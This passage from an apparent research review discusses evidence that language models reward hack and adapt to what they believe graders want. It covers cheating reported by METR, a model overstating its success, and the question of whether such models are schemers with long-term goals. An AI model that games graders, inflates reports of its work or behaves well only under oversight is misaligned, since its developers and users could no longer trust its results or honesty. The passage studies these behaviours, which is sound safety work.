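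The researchers also used choices of programming style that make no practical difference, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, sensitivity to the grader rose during training, while results for conflicts between users, developers and European law changed little. They separately tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward hack. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original.

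This is the most direct evidence against the argument from stated tasks, because behaviour depended on beliefs about the grader even though the task was clear and no score appeared in the context. But the increase comes from a single training run, on checkpoints without safety training, and mostly from short tasks. It was also uneven, with mixed evidence on two of the four main sets. No one trained a comparison model with the grading rule stated, so we can't say that hiding the rule caused the change.

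More recent models show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that it was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. They also report that in June 2026 the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

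### A general pursuit of reward or a collection of habits

Scheming means behaving well under training or oversight in order to pursue a different goal later. How much these findings should raise concern about scheming depends partly on what the models have learned.

On one reading, the models have learned a general habit of working out what will earn reward and doing it. This would explain why the late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour to suit newly described graders, in matters as different as honesty and quotation marks. It would also explain why the documents that Højmark and colleagues used made Redwood's models more sensitive to the grader, even though the documents never mentioned the particular tricks those models had learned. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the late o3 checkpoint followed hints about reward more often than the early one did. It did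 not follow a hint labelled as a cost or a loss, so it was responding to what the label meant.

The blogger nostalgebraist defends a narrower reading in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, which distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Claude Opus, for instance, tends to make its work look more successful than it is. A user can easily get it to acknowledge that this is unwelcome, but not to stop. A model that was flexibly trying to please the user, or a judge standing in for the user, should change its approach once it knows what the user dislikes, whereas a reflex would persist. Nostalgebraist also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't cheat in ordinary use.

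Schoen objected that models do reward hack fairly regularly in everyday programming, and that experiments by Højmark and colleagues show models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. Nostalgebraist accepted that models adapt this way but maintained that it depends on the context. The two disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. Another commenter suggested that the important difference might be between long unsupervised runs and short ones with frequent feedback from a person. Training episodes tend to be long and unsupervised, while everyday use tends to involve short runs with frequent feedback, so casual experience can't separate the two explanations.

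Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Physics of RL* gives a reason for each reading in its discussion. Training on diverse tasks may favour a general strategy, such as thinking about reward, if what the model learns in one task carries over to others. But a drive specific to one context may make the best strategy in that context easier to find and learn.

If the habits are narrow, developers can look for the settings that trigger them and correct the training tasks responsible. If the model instead pursues reward in general, correcting one grader may only teach it what the corrected grader rewards, and good results in an alignment test may mean that the model detected what the test rewarded.

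Neither reading establishes that a model has long-term goals. A model might pursue only the reward for its current episode, or it might pursue high scores so that its developers won't modify it and it can gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these cases, because both kinds of model do what they think is rewarded while a grader is present. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* calls the second kind "essentially schemers". It expects the first kind not to hide its behaviour to stay in use, because reward from later episodes isn't part of its goal.

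The usual training setup gives no direct reward for influence over later episodes, just as ordinary RL gave Lin and colleagues' agents no reason to collect clues for their next attempt. However, a model that already had a long-term goal and cooperated with training would get the same scores as one without such a goal, so the scores alone would not remove the goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which compares the risks from several kinds of reward-seeking AI, therefore also considers how much a slight motive for long-term power would change the outcomes. Emergent misalignment doesn't settle whether a model has long-term goals either, since a model that frames a colleague in a test need not have a plan that lasts beyond the conversation.

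A model can be unreliable without any such plan. If it keeps its promises only when it believes a grader rewards honesty, its developers can't count on its honesty where there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool.
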